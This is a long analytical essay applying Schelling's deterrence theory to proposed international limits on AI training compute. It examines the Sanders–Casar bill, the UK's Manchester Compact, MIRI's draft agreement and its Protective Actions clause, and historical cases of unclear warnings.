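# Specific and Vague Threats in Deterrence, and How They Apply to Limits on AI Computing Power

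## What a threat can specify, and what a compute limit is

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Governments deter one another with threats of sanctions, blockade or war, and their own citizens with criminal law. Anyone making such a threat must decide how specific to be. A government can name the exact act it forbids and exactly how it will respond, or it can warn of grave consequences and leave the details unstated. Strategists have argued about this choice since the early Cold War.

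Any group of states that tried to ban the most advanced AI development would face the same choice. Naming their enforcement measures in advance might make the ban more credible, but it might also make a conflict more likely. The ban would probably set its limit in computing power ("compute"), which is much easier to measure than intelligence. No such ban is in force, so the evidence has to come from older cases, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, and from the theory of coercion.

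### The vocabulary of coercion

Most of that theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling and two books, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling distinguished brute force, such as an army seizing a hill, from coercion, such as an army threatening to hurt the hill's defenders unless they leave. Only coercion leaves the defenders a decision to make. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a guide to Schelling for military officers, emphasizes that coercion therefore needs the target's cooperation, however grudging, and that a much weaker state can refuse to give it. The United States tried to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s, but North Vietnam held out and eventually coerced the United States by making victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept.

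Coercion covers both deterrence and compellence, a word Schelling coined. A deterrent threat keeps an adversary from starting something. A compellent threat makes an adversary do something, which includes stopping what it is already doing. The two must be worded differently because a compellent threat needs a deadline. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Soviets he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this "exceedingly bad strategy", since the Soviets needed only to stall until their missiles in Cuba were working. A deterrent threat doesn't need a deadline, because whoever makes it can specify what would trigger a response and then wait for years.

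A compute ban would involve both kinds of threat. AI companies already train very large models, so the states behind the ban would first need to tell them to stop and set a deadline. After that, the states would be telling them not to start again.

Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will carry out the threat. The target always has some reason for doubt. The threatener doesn't have to act if the threat works, but if it fails, carrying it out would hurt the threatener too, which gives it a strong reason not to. Slantchev describes several ways to address this problem, including giving up one's own freedom to back down, and illustrates it with two states in a crisis, each of which can escalate or hold back. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. When neither state can commit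 itself, each escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one state first visibly destroys its own means of retreat, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 5, so it gives way and the first state gains 1. A detailed public threat might commit a state in the same way, if leaders really do find it hard to back down from one.

Glenn Snyder, a political scientist writing at about the same time as Schelling, distinguished denial from punishment. Denial deters by convincing the target that the act will fail, while punishment deters by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Seizing a laboratory's chips would be denial, and cutting its country off from foreign banks would be punishment. Bombing the data centre would be partly denial and partly punishment.

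The last term is assurance, the promise that a target which complies will not be harmed. A threat depends on this promise. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of someone with a gun who threatens to shoot if another person takes one more step. The threat works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe.

### The four parts of a threat

A threat has four parts, and its maker can be specific or vague about each one separately. The wordings below are invented examples for a limit on the number of AI chips in one place.

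| Part of the threat | An exact wording | A vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act | No site may hold more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | No one may build dangerous AI |
| The evidence that triggers a response | Inspectors count the chips, or the owner refuses entry for 14 days | We will act if we judge that a violation is under way |
| The response | Chip exports to the country stop within 30 days | All options remain on the table |
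| The conditions for stopping | Exports resume when inspectors have sealed the surplus chips | Silence |

Even if each of the four parts could only be specific or vague, there would be sixteen different threats. Many states say exactly where the line is but not how they would respond. A state can also threaten a precise and severe punishment for an offence that nobody can define.

If a threat is vague about which acts would trigger it, an opponent can use what strategists call salami tactics, taking what it wants in steps too small to provoke a response. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train with, then a division to keep order along the border, and then closing the road to West Berlin. No single step is plainly an invasion. The American answer to this problem was to station troops in Europe. They could not have won a land war, but the Soviets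 could not have got past them without an attack too large to be mistaken for anything else. Such an attack would also have killed many Americans, which made it hard to believe that Washington would do nothing. A numerical limit on computing power is an attempt to get some of the same clarity in writing, but it has no counterpart to the troops.

The rule about evidence gets less attention and may cause more trouble. Any alarm sensitive enough to catch a real violation will sometimes go off for an innocent reason. Slantchev's example is the American bomber force, which kept aircraft aloft during the Cold War so that they could head for Soviet targets in a crisis. A radio fault that blocked an order to turn back could have started a war. To guard against false alarms, the Air Force made its threat a little less automatic. Crews flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless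 they received an explicit order to attack.

Threateners easily forget the conditions for stopping. Slantchev points to the *Iliad*, in which the Trojans keep trying to burn the ships of the Greek army besieging them, even though the Greeks could not leave without those ships.

### When a threat deters

Let G be what the target expects to gain by violating the ban and getting away with it, and let L be what it expects to lose if the response comes. Let d be the chance that someone detects the violation, and q the target's estimate of the chance that detection leads to a response. The target then puts its chance of suffering the response at dq.

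Suppose the response also stops the project, as seizing the chips would. The violator gains G with probability 1 − dq and loses L with probability dq. Violating is a bad bet when dqL is larger than (1 − dq)G, which rearranges to:

dq > G/(G + L)

Suppose instead that the response only punishes. The violator now keeps G whatever happens, and the threat deters when:

dqL > G

The gap between the two conditions widens as the gain grows relative to the loss. If the loss is four times the gain, a response that stops the project deters once dq exceeds 0.2, and one that only punishes deters once dq exceeds 0.25. If the loss equals the gain, these thresholds rise to 0.5 and 1. Because dq is a probability and cannot exceed 1, punishment alone cannot deter a target that expects to gain at least as much as it could lose. A response that stops the project still can, but if the gain is nine times the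 loss, dq must exceed 0.9.

That last case may be the relevant one for AI. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A leader who believes Trump's claim puts G above almost anything that sanctions could take away, while one who thinks ASI would destroy whoever built it has a negative G and needs no threat. Disagreement about G is enormous, and the wording of a government's threat changes G very little.

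A threat's wording affects the other terms. If the forbidden act is defined exactly, inspectors know what to look for, which should raise d, and a violator has less room to argue that nothing happened, which should raise q. Naming the response fixes L, for better or worse, whereas the target must otherwise guess it. But responses with a large L usually also do more harm to the government that carries them out, so announcing a more frightening response may lower q as it raises L. This is only a tendency, and Slantchev's lecture sets out to disprove the common claim that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener.

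Because d and q multiply, the lower one is, the higher the other must be. Suppose again that the loss is four times the gain and that a response stops the project. If monitors catch half of all violations, the target is deterred only if it thinks a response to a detected violation is at least 40% likely. If they catch a quarter, it has to think a response is at least 80% likely. If they catch fewer than a fifth, the threat can't deter the target, however strong the resolve behind it or however it is worded.

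The same calculation can include assurance. Let a be the chance that the target suffers the loss even though it complied, perhaps because of a false alarm or because the threatener wanted an excuse. Complying then has an expected loss of aL, and the first condition becomes dq > (G + aL)/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, a 10% chance of undeserved punishment raises the threshold for dq from 0.2 to 0.28. If a is as high as dq, the target is as likely to suffer the loss by complying as by cheating, so the threat does not deter. A loose rule about evidence can therefore raise both d and a, and the increase in a can cancel the deterrence gained from the increase in d.

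All of these numbers are the target's own judgments, and the threatener can only guess at them. The calculation also treats a government as one calm person making a single decision. Real governments have factions, and some would accept large losses to avoid being seen to give in. Schelling's theory grew out of a contest between two nuclear powers that would almost certainly have noticed an invasion of Europe. A secret training run is harder to detect, and the party behind it might be a company that its own government only partly controls.

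### What a compute limit counts

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, a computer feeds it text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters little by little to improve the model's output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, which are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 12 followed by 24 zeros.

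No single chip could perform 10^25 operations in a reasonable time. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022 and that is still used as a unit of measurement, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one machine, and use it for one long job called a training run. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations, and 1,000 would take nine and a half months.

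A compute red line is a limit, stated in computing terms, that is supposed to bring a response if crossed. It can cap the total operations in a training run or the number of chips in one place. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which put newer and older chips on the same scale. A developer who trained for long enough on 1,000 chips would break a cap of 10^25 operations but stay under a cap of 10,000 chips.

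Compute is the usual proxy for dangerous AI development for practical reasons. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then a ban meant to prevent it has failed. Ideas and data are also essential, but they can be emailed across borders. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical objects, only a handful of companies can make the best ones, and they use a lot of power in large numbers. For example, 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. More training compute has also tended to produce more capable models, though how reliable the proxy remains as training methods improve is in dispute.

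### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, no international ban on advanced AI exists. The US proposal furthest along on paper is a domestic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It is not law, and *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It is still a useful example because it is exact in some of the four parts and very vague in others.

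The bill would pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That threshold is a precise red line for compute, but the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is less precise. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, first described the ban as covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the bill itself covers systems that exceed human performance in most of those tasks. Going from matching human performance to exceeding it could take a few months of development, or years.

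A ban on any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, is even looser. The bill lists six such traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with automating research, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems already in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In terms of the inequality, this is a problem of assurance, because a company trying to comply could not be confident of avoiding punishment.

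The bill is specific about the domestic response. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, though their summary does not define it. The bill uses denial as well as punishment, since a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

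Almost none of this precision extends to other countries. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Their summary names no other coercive measure against other countries, and it gives no trigger for export controls. This is perhaps to be expected, since a court can imprison an American executive, and few people doubt that it would, but no court has that power over China.

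Sanders had already introduced a blunter compute limit in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. The export restriction comes closer to a complete threat against foreign governments, because it specifies both the measure and how a country can avoid it. This bill has not become law either.

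Britain's proposal is international and much less definite. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The announcement sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Compact is so far a set of aims, and the announcement includes no compute figure or enforcement measure.

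The G20 may not want to add the missing parts. In September 2026 its members backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). That month Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. One has to look outside government for a text that names measures against a state that breaks an international ban, up to and including military ones. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, does this.

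## The case for naming the enforcement measures

MIRI's draft says openly that states might sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of anyone trying to build ASI. The argument for this openness is that a government can't avoid a response it didn't foresee, and that a coalition finds it harder to do nothing once it has announced exactly what it will do, because everyone can check whether it followed through.

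The earlier example of the deterrence inequality illustrates the claim about foresight. In that example, the threat deters a ruler only if he thinks a response to a detected violation is at least 40% likely. Suppose the coalition has privately decided to act and the true likelihood is 80%, but its public statements were so guarded that he guesses 30%. He builds, the coalition attacks, and both sides are worse off than if the coalition had spoken plainly.

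The same arithmetic shows when an honest announcement would hurt. If the true chance that the coalition will act is 30% and the ruler guesses 50%, the announcement would remove the doubt that was holding him back. Being clear therefore helps a coalition that is more willing to act than the ruler thinks.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The theory behind the claim about commitment comes mostly from Schelling, who illustrated it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale.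 The buyer gains by limiting his options in a way the seller can see.

Some threats need no such device. A country that says it will fight if invaded is only describing what it would do anyway. But a country that threatens massive retaliation for a small encroachment would rather not carry it out, and once the encroachment has happened, retaliating can no longer prevent it. Both sides then want a way out. The target can foresee this, so any loophole it sees weakens the threat. Schelling concluded that a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion".

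He thought that whoever makes the threat should carefully define both the forbidden act and the response. The forbidden act should be visible, even if the choice is a little arbitrary. A rule against carrying weapons, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule against intending to use them. A compute limit is also arbitrary, since nothing special happens when someone plugs in the ten-thousandth chip.

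The punishment has to be visible too. Schelling's example is the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the American Marshall Plan of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 it announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and the others less. But it had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and the announcement was hard to take seriously. A warning of "serious consequences" for a compute violation has the same defect, because a cancelled summit could pass for the consequences.

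Governments can also use public ceremony to commit themselves. In December 1954 the United States signed a defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan, then usually called Formosa, and the following month Congress passed a resolution in support. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, argued that these acts created an obligation as well as reporting one, because the United States would have lost so much prestige by backing down after them. He added that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small territory it cared about.

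A footnote to that chapter describes a more automatic commitment. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize if the country came under armed attack, even without a government order, and to treat any government order to stop as false. States enforcing a compute ban could copy this for their milder measures, though probably no one would want it for airstrikes. Each state could pass a law that halts chip exports automatically once inspectors report a violation, so that the response doesn't depend on a minister's willingness to act.

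Not all of Schelling's writing supports naming the response, however. His best example of a credible commitment is West Berlin, where the boundary was exact and Western troops stood behind it. He noted that the West's obligation to the city as a whole was much vaguer, and that when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments chose to interpret that obligation in a way that let them leave the wall standing. But even for West Berlin, the Americans never specified their military response. Berlin is therefore good evidence for defining the forbidden act exactly, but it gives little support to naming the response.

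He also warned against making a threat depend on one critical amount. A threat to end all foreign aid to a country that misuses some of it is too painful for both sides to be believable. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. By this reasoning, a published schedule of small penalties would be a better way to enforce a compute ban than a single threshold with one drastic punishment.

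### Article XII of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an Executive Council. The parties would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations and put all but small clusters of AI chips under a technical body's supervision. Article XII covers "Protective Actions."

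Before using that article, a state that suspects another party of cheating can demand an explanation under Article XI. The accused state must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The drafters chose these short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force, though they admit that no agreement can prevent a state from acting sooner.

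Article XII lets any party act without a ruling when there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at building or deploying ASI in violation of the agreement. The suspect can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the coalition. The drafters base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which they stretch to cover pre-emptive action because ASI could arrive very quickly.

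Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Milder approaches normally come first: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. States can skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Protective Actions may include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, intercepting or seizing chip clusters, launching military strikes on AI hardware and physically disabling the facilities that make AI development possible.

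The limits on these powers take up more of the article than the powers do. A state that acts must minimize harm to civilians where practical, and it can't use the action to annex territory or change a regime. When it begins, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and commits it to stop under stated conditions. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the state itself concludes that the threat has passed.

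These stopping conditions provide the assurance that threateners easily forget to give. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that the victim of coercion must know what is wanted and may also need to know what is not wanted. A government whose data centres are under attack has to believe that giving up the chips will end the attacks, and that the attackers aren't trying to overthrow it. The statement about a particular attack may come out only after the attack, but everyone would have been able to read the general conditions in the agreement years earlier.

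The parties also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations and not to retaliate for them. This promise is probably most useful for restraining parties that were not attacked. If the United States struck a data centre in a third country, for example, China would already have agreed not to respond. The promise is less reassuring about the target itself. A target that had signed the agreement could argue that the attack was not measured, and one that had not signed would have promised nothing.

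Finally, the Executive Council reviews each action. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same remedies as for any other violation. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, the Council works by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own strike. In another version of *Article XII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Council must also report its review to a conference of all the parties, which would at least make a blocked finding embarrassing.

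Scher and colleagues concede that they could have left this implicit, "as similar agreements often do", but they give two reasons for spelling it out. First, deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when the incentives are clear, especially for leaders who wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them. Second, an explicit text can restrict the use of force.

The case for restricting force may be the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on any theory of credibility. States have attacked weapons programmes without a treaty permitting it, as in the strikes on Iran that the drafters cite as a precedent. If governments are going to consider force anyway, rules about what to attack, what to make public and when to stop could make its use less dangerous, even if they deter no one.

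### What the text leaves open

Under Article XII, a party "may" undertake Protective Actions but is never required to. The rest of the agreement does not oblige signatories to enforce the ban on outsiders either. According to MIRI's summary, they need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end. If a rogue state built an enormous data centre and every party did nothing, none would have broken a promise to use force.

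Schelling (1980) advised against this wording in *Strategy with a Random Ingredient*, a part of *The Strategy of Conflict*, writing that as a rule "one must threaten that he *will* act, not that he *may* act". A government that says it may act admits that it is still free to decide. If it then does nothing, nobody has caught it bluffing, but its opponent has learned that it prefers not to act when it has the choice. Schelling made an exception for dangers that neither side fully controls, such as a crisis that could slide into war by accident. This exception would not cover a seizure of chips under Article XII, which would be a deliberate decision.

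The number of parties might partly make up for this. If five states could each act alone and each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. But their decisions would not be independent, because each state would prefer that another took the risk, and a reason for one to hesitate would often be a reason for all of them.

The obvious explanation for "may" is political, because few governments would sign a treaty that obliged them to bomb another country, particularly one with nuclear weapons. Even NATO's mutual defence clause commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary". NATO made up for that discretion with troops, joint planning and decades of exercises, none of which a new AI agreement would have at first.

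Article XII also doesn't match measures to violations. A laboratory hiding twenty H100s and a government halfway through training an ASI could both be breaking the agreement, and the only guidance on how the responses should differ is that they must be necessary and proportionate. A MIRI post about countries that stay outside the agreement describes "gradually escalating" actions, from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Under Article XII, sanctions and other milder approaches normally come before Protective Actions, but nothing puts a cyberattack before a seizure, or a seizure before an airstrike. Since a large cluster can finish a training run in weeks, a government could call almost any serious violation time-sensitive and skip the milder steps.

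The evidence rule is even looser. Other parts of the agreement forbid exceeding exact limits on operations and chips, but Article XII requires evidence of activities "aimed at" ASI, so crossing a numerical limit doesn't clearly justify a Protective Action. A government caught with too many chips could say that it was modelling the climate, and the dispute would then be about its intentions, which inspectors can't check the way they can check a number. The article also doesn't say what makes evidence credible, and each party can apparently judge for itself. A state that complied could therefore be punished because of a rival's mistaken intelligence, which gives it less reason to comply.

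### Yudkowsky on predictable force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, is the best-known advocate of naming the enforcement measures openly. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make explicit that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. Some readers took this as a disguised call for violence by individuals. He answered them at length in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

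In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares enforcing the ban on ASI with taxation. Force ultimately backs tax laws, but people know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes. In a well-run state, violence comes from a short list of sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn. He wants force against ASI to be likewise "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

He argues that force could work only if governments used it together, because only they can impose a rule that covers every data centre in the world. A superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere, so a ban has to apply everywhere. An attack on one company would accomplish nothing, because its competitors would buy the chips and continue the work.

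Yudkowsky's hardest example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that it must "shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons". He doubts that North Korea would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons, since it would expect to suffer far more than its enemies. But he does not think the world should let the ban collapse out of fear that it might. The warning is a compellent threat, but as worded it sets no deadline, so North Korea could keep training AI while it negotiated.

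The argument depends on what the great powers believe. Yudkowsky wants them to communicate that they are more terrified of superintelligence than they are reluctant to use force. If that were true, they would have little trouble committing themselves. Like a country that says it will resist invasion, they would be describing what they would do anyway, because destroying the data centre would still save their lives after the threat had failed to deter. They would only need to make themselves understood, and plain words would help them do so. If they only half believed in the danger, plain words would run into the difficulty that Schelling described, and North Korea would have reason to expect them to back down.

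*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, makes a similar argument about leaders who don't share this fear. It concedes that a state might gamble if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It suggests that even these leaders would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia and other major powers made it "crystal clear" that they would respond in self-defence. But some leaders inside the coalition might also believe the chance of extinction is 5%, and they would have to order the strike.

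The comparison with tax law also exposes a weakness in Article XII. Taxpayers deal with a few authorities, and courts interpret the rules. Under the draft, any party could decide that the evidence was credible and choose a measure from the list. If the coalition grew to a hundred states, there would be a hundred possible attackers. By Yudkowsky's own standard, an agreement that gave the decision to one body, or to a few named states, would come closer to law.

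### Did unclear warnings cause the wars of 1939 and 1990?

Yudkowsky supports his case with two wars that he thinks clearer language might have prevented. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, without professional diplomats to explain them, and mistook their polite wording for weakness. He adds that a similar misunderstanding is thought to have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

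Britain's original guarantee was somewhat vague. On 31 March 1939 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that Britain would give Poland "all support in their power" if Germany clearly threatened Polish independence and the Poles resisted. He did not mention Poland's borders. The next day The Times pointed out that Britain had not promised to defend every inch of them, which left room to bargain over Danzig, the mostly German city that Hitler was demanding.

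By August little of that vagueness remained. Germany had just announced that it would sign a pact with the Soviet Union, and some people in Berlin thought Britain would now stay out. Chamberlain wrote to Hitler on 22 August that there could be "no greater mistake". In the letter, printed in *The British War Blue Book*, he recalled the charge that Britain could have prevented the war of 1914 by making its position clearer, and said that this time there would be "no such tragic misunderstanding". In the text given in WW2DB's *Messages Between Chamberlain/UK Government and Hitler*, the government also says it is prepared "to employ without delay all the forces at their command".

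The British ambassador delivered the letter the next day. Hitler replied that he had taken note of Britain's intention to help Poland and that it would not change Germany's course. So he understood the warning, whether or not he believed it, and he had reasons to doubt it. At Munich a year earlier, Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia, and on the day Chamberlain wrote, Hitler told his generals that the leaders he had met there were "little worms". Britain also had no practical way to get an army to Poland.

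On 25 August 1939 Britain and Poland signed a formal alliance, and Hitler called off an invasion planned for the following morning. Britain's clear commitment may have influenced him, but he also learned that day that Italy would not fight beside him. He still invaded on 1 September.

Historians still disagree about what Hitler expected. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Hitler had blundered into a general war while trying to repeat his success at Munich. If so, he did not believe Britain would fight, and Britain needed evidence of resolve more than better wording. Gerhard Weinberg later argued that Hitler regretted having settled at Munich and was determined to have his war this time, even at the risk of fighting Britain and France, in which case probably no warning would have worked. Neither account makes soft wording the main reason deterrence failed.

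The American signals of July 1990 were unclear. As Iraqi troops gathered near the border, a State Department spokeswoman said that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait. On 25 July the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, though she urged him to settle it peacefully. When he invaded on 2 August, nobody had told him that doing so would mean war with the United States.

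But Glaspie had no hidden decision to communicate, because the American government had not resolved to fight for Kuwait. It worked out its response only after the invasion. She could have delivered a firmer message only if her superiors had first adopted a firmer policy, or if she had bluffed.

A firmer message might not have worked either. Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist who studied the case in 1992, criticized the American effort at deterrence as inconsistent, but she thought that even a better one might have failed because Saddam believed the United States was already working to undermine him. According to the Iraqi transcript of the July meeting, he told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. This suggests he had considered war with the United States and doubted its stamina.

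Saddam received a much clearer warning in the following months. In November the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to remove Iraq from Kuwait if it had not left by 15 January 1991. The phrase is a euphemism for force, but few people can have misunderstood it with half a million American troops arriving in the region. Saddam stayed, and the war began two days after the deadline. His refusal to leave is only partial evidence that a clearer warning in July would have failed, since giving up a conquest in public is much harder than never starting one.

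A better example for Yudkowsky comes from the Korean War, which Schelling discusses in *The Art of Commitment*. In the autumn of 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, China tried seriously to warn that it would fight if they occupied the whole country. Schelling couldn't tell whether the Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or didn't believe it. But China meant its threat, and he was sure that if the Americans had taken it in, they would not have left their forces so exposed. Even so, the warning may have failed because of how it was delivered rather than how it was worded. China had no diplomatic relations with the United States and sent its main warning through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, whom officials in Washington already considered unreliable.

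## The case for leaving the response open

A coalition could define the violation exactly but say little about how it would respond, instead of publishing a list like the one in Article XII. Governments often do this, most famously with nuclear weapons. American officials have called that approach "calculated ambiguity."

One reason to leave the response open is that a coalition can't know what violations will look like in five years. Bombing a data centre makes sense while a model is still being trained there. Once someone has copied the finished model to other computers, the same strike might kill people and achieve very little. If the coalition had promised that strike, it would have to choose between a useless attack and a broken promise. A vague threat would leave it free to look for the copies instead.

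Leaving the response open also lets a violator back down quietly. If the coalition sabotages a training run and neither side mentions it, the violator can drop the project without seeming to give in. A published schedule of penalties would make every violation a public test of both sides' resolve.

Leaving the response open can also deter a ruler more than announcing it, because he has to allow for a harsher penalty. Suppose he expects to gain $60 billion from a violation, would keep the money whatever happened, and sees a 50% chance of a response. If the coalition has announced sanctions that would cost him $100 billion, his expected loss is $50 billion, so he goes ahead. If it has announced nothing, he might think a response has an 80% chance of being those sanctions and a 20% chance of being something that would cost him $500 billion. The average response would then cost him $180 billion,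 so his expected loss is $90 billion and he holds back. Announcing the $500 billion measure would not deter him if he saw only a 10% chance that the coalition would use it, because his expected loss would again be $50 billion. He can also prepare for a penalty he knows about, for instance by stockpiling chips before an export ban.

All of this depends on his fear of that fifth case. The coalition's silence about its response would encourage a ruler who expected only a diplomatic protest, and a ruler who badly wants superintelligence has a motive to underestimate the response.

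### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling described a way to make a drastic response frightening without promising to carry it out. It is the exception to his rule that people making threats should say they will act, not that they may.

His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat, one of whom won't row. If the other threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would mean choosing to die. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it creates a chance of capsizing that the rocker can tolerate for a few minutes but can't fully control. The danger is real even though the rocker wants to live, and the other person can end it by rowing.

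So the threatener chooses only a risk of disaster, and people who would refuse certain death will often accept a small chance of it. The threat can also still work after failing once. If the target holds out and nothing terrible happens, the target has learned little, since surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safer.

Schelling calculated how small the risk of disaster can be and still deter. If the target gains 1 by defying the threat and loses X in a disaster, the risk must exceed 1/(1 + X). This is the earlier threshold for a response that stops the project, G/(G + L), with G = 1 and L = X. If a war would cost the target more than nineteen times what it hoped to gain, a one-in-twenty risk of war is enough. If the target goes ahead anyway, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance that no war follows.

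The risk also has an upper limit, because disaster can strike before the target has had time to comply. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun, and the car may crash before he does. Suppose the harm to each side from a disaster would be nineteen times what that side stands to gain, and that a target that complies faces a fifth of the risk it would face if it didn't. The risk must then be above 5% to deter the target and below 25% to be worth creating. If the harm to the threatener would instead be ninety-nine times its gain, the upper limit falls to 5%, and no level of risk would both deter the target and be worth creating.

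Schelling thought the ideal device would be a little box with a roulette wheel inside that could set off total war. Its owner would tell the Russians the odds and prove that the wheel would spin every day until they complied and that nobody could stop it. He also considered a risk of 1% for every week of defiance. At that rate, the cumulative risk reaches about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. This growing risk gives a compellent threat some of the urgency that would otherwise require a deadline.

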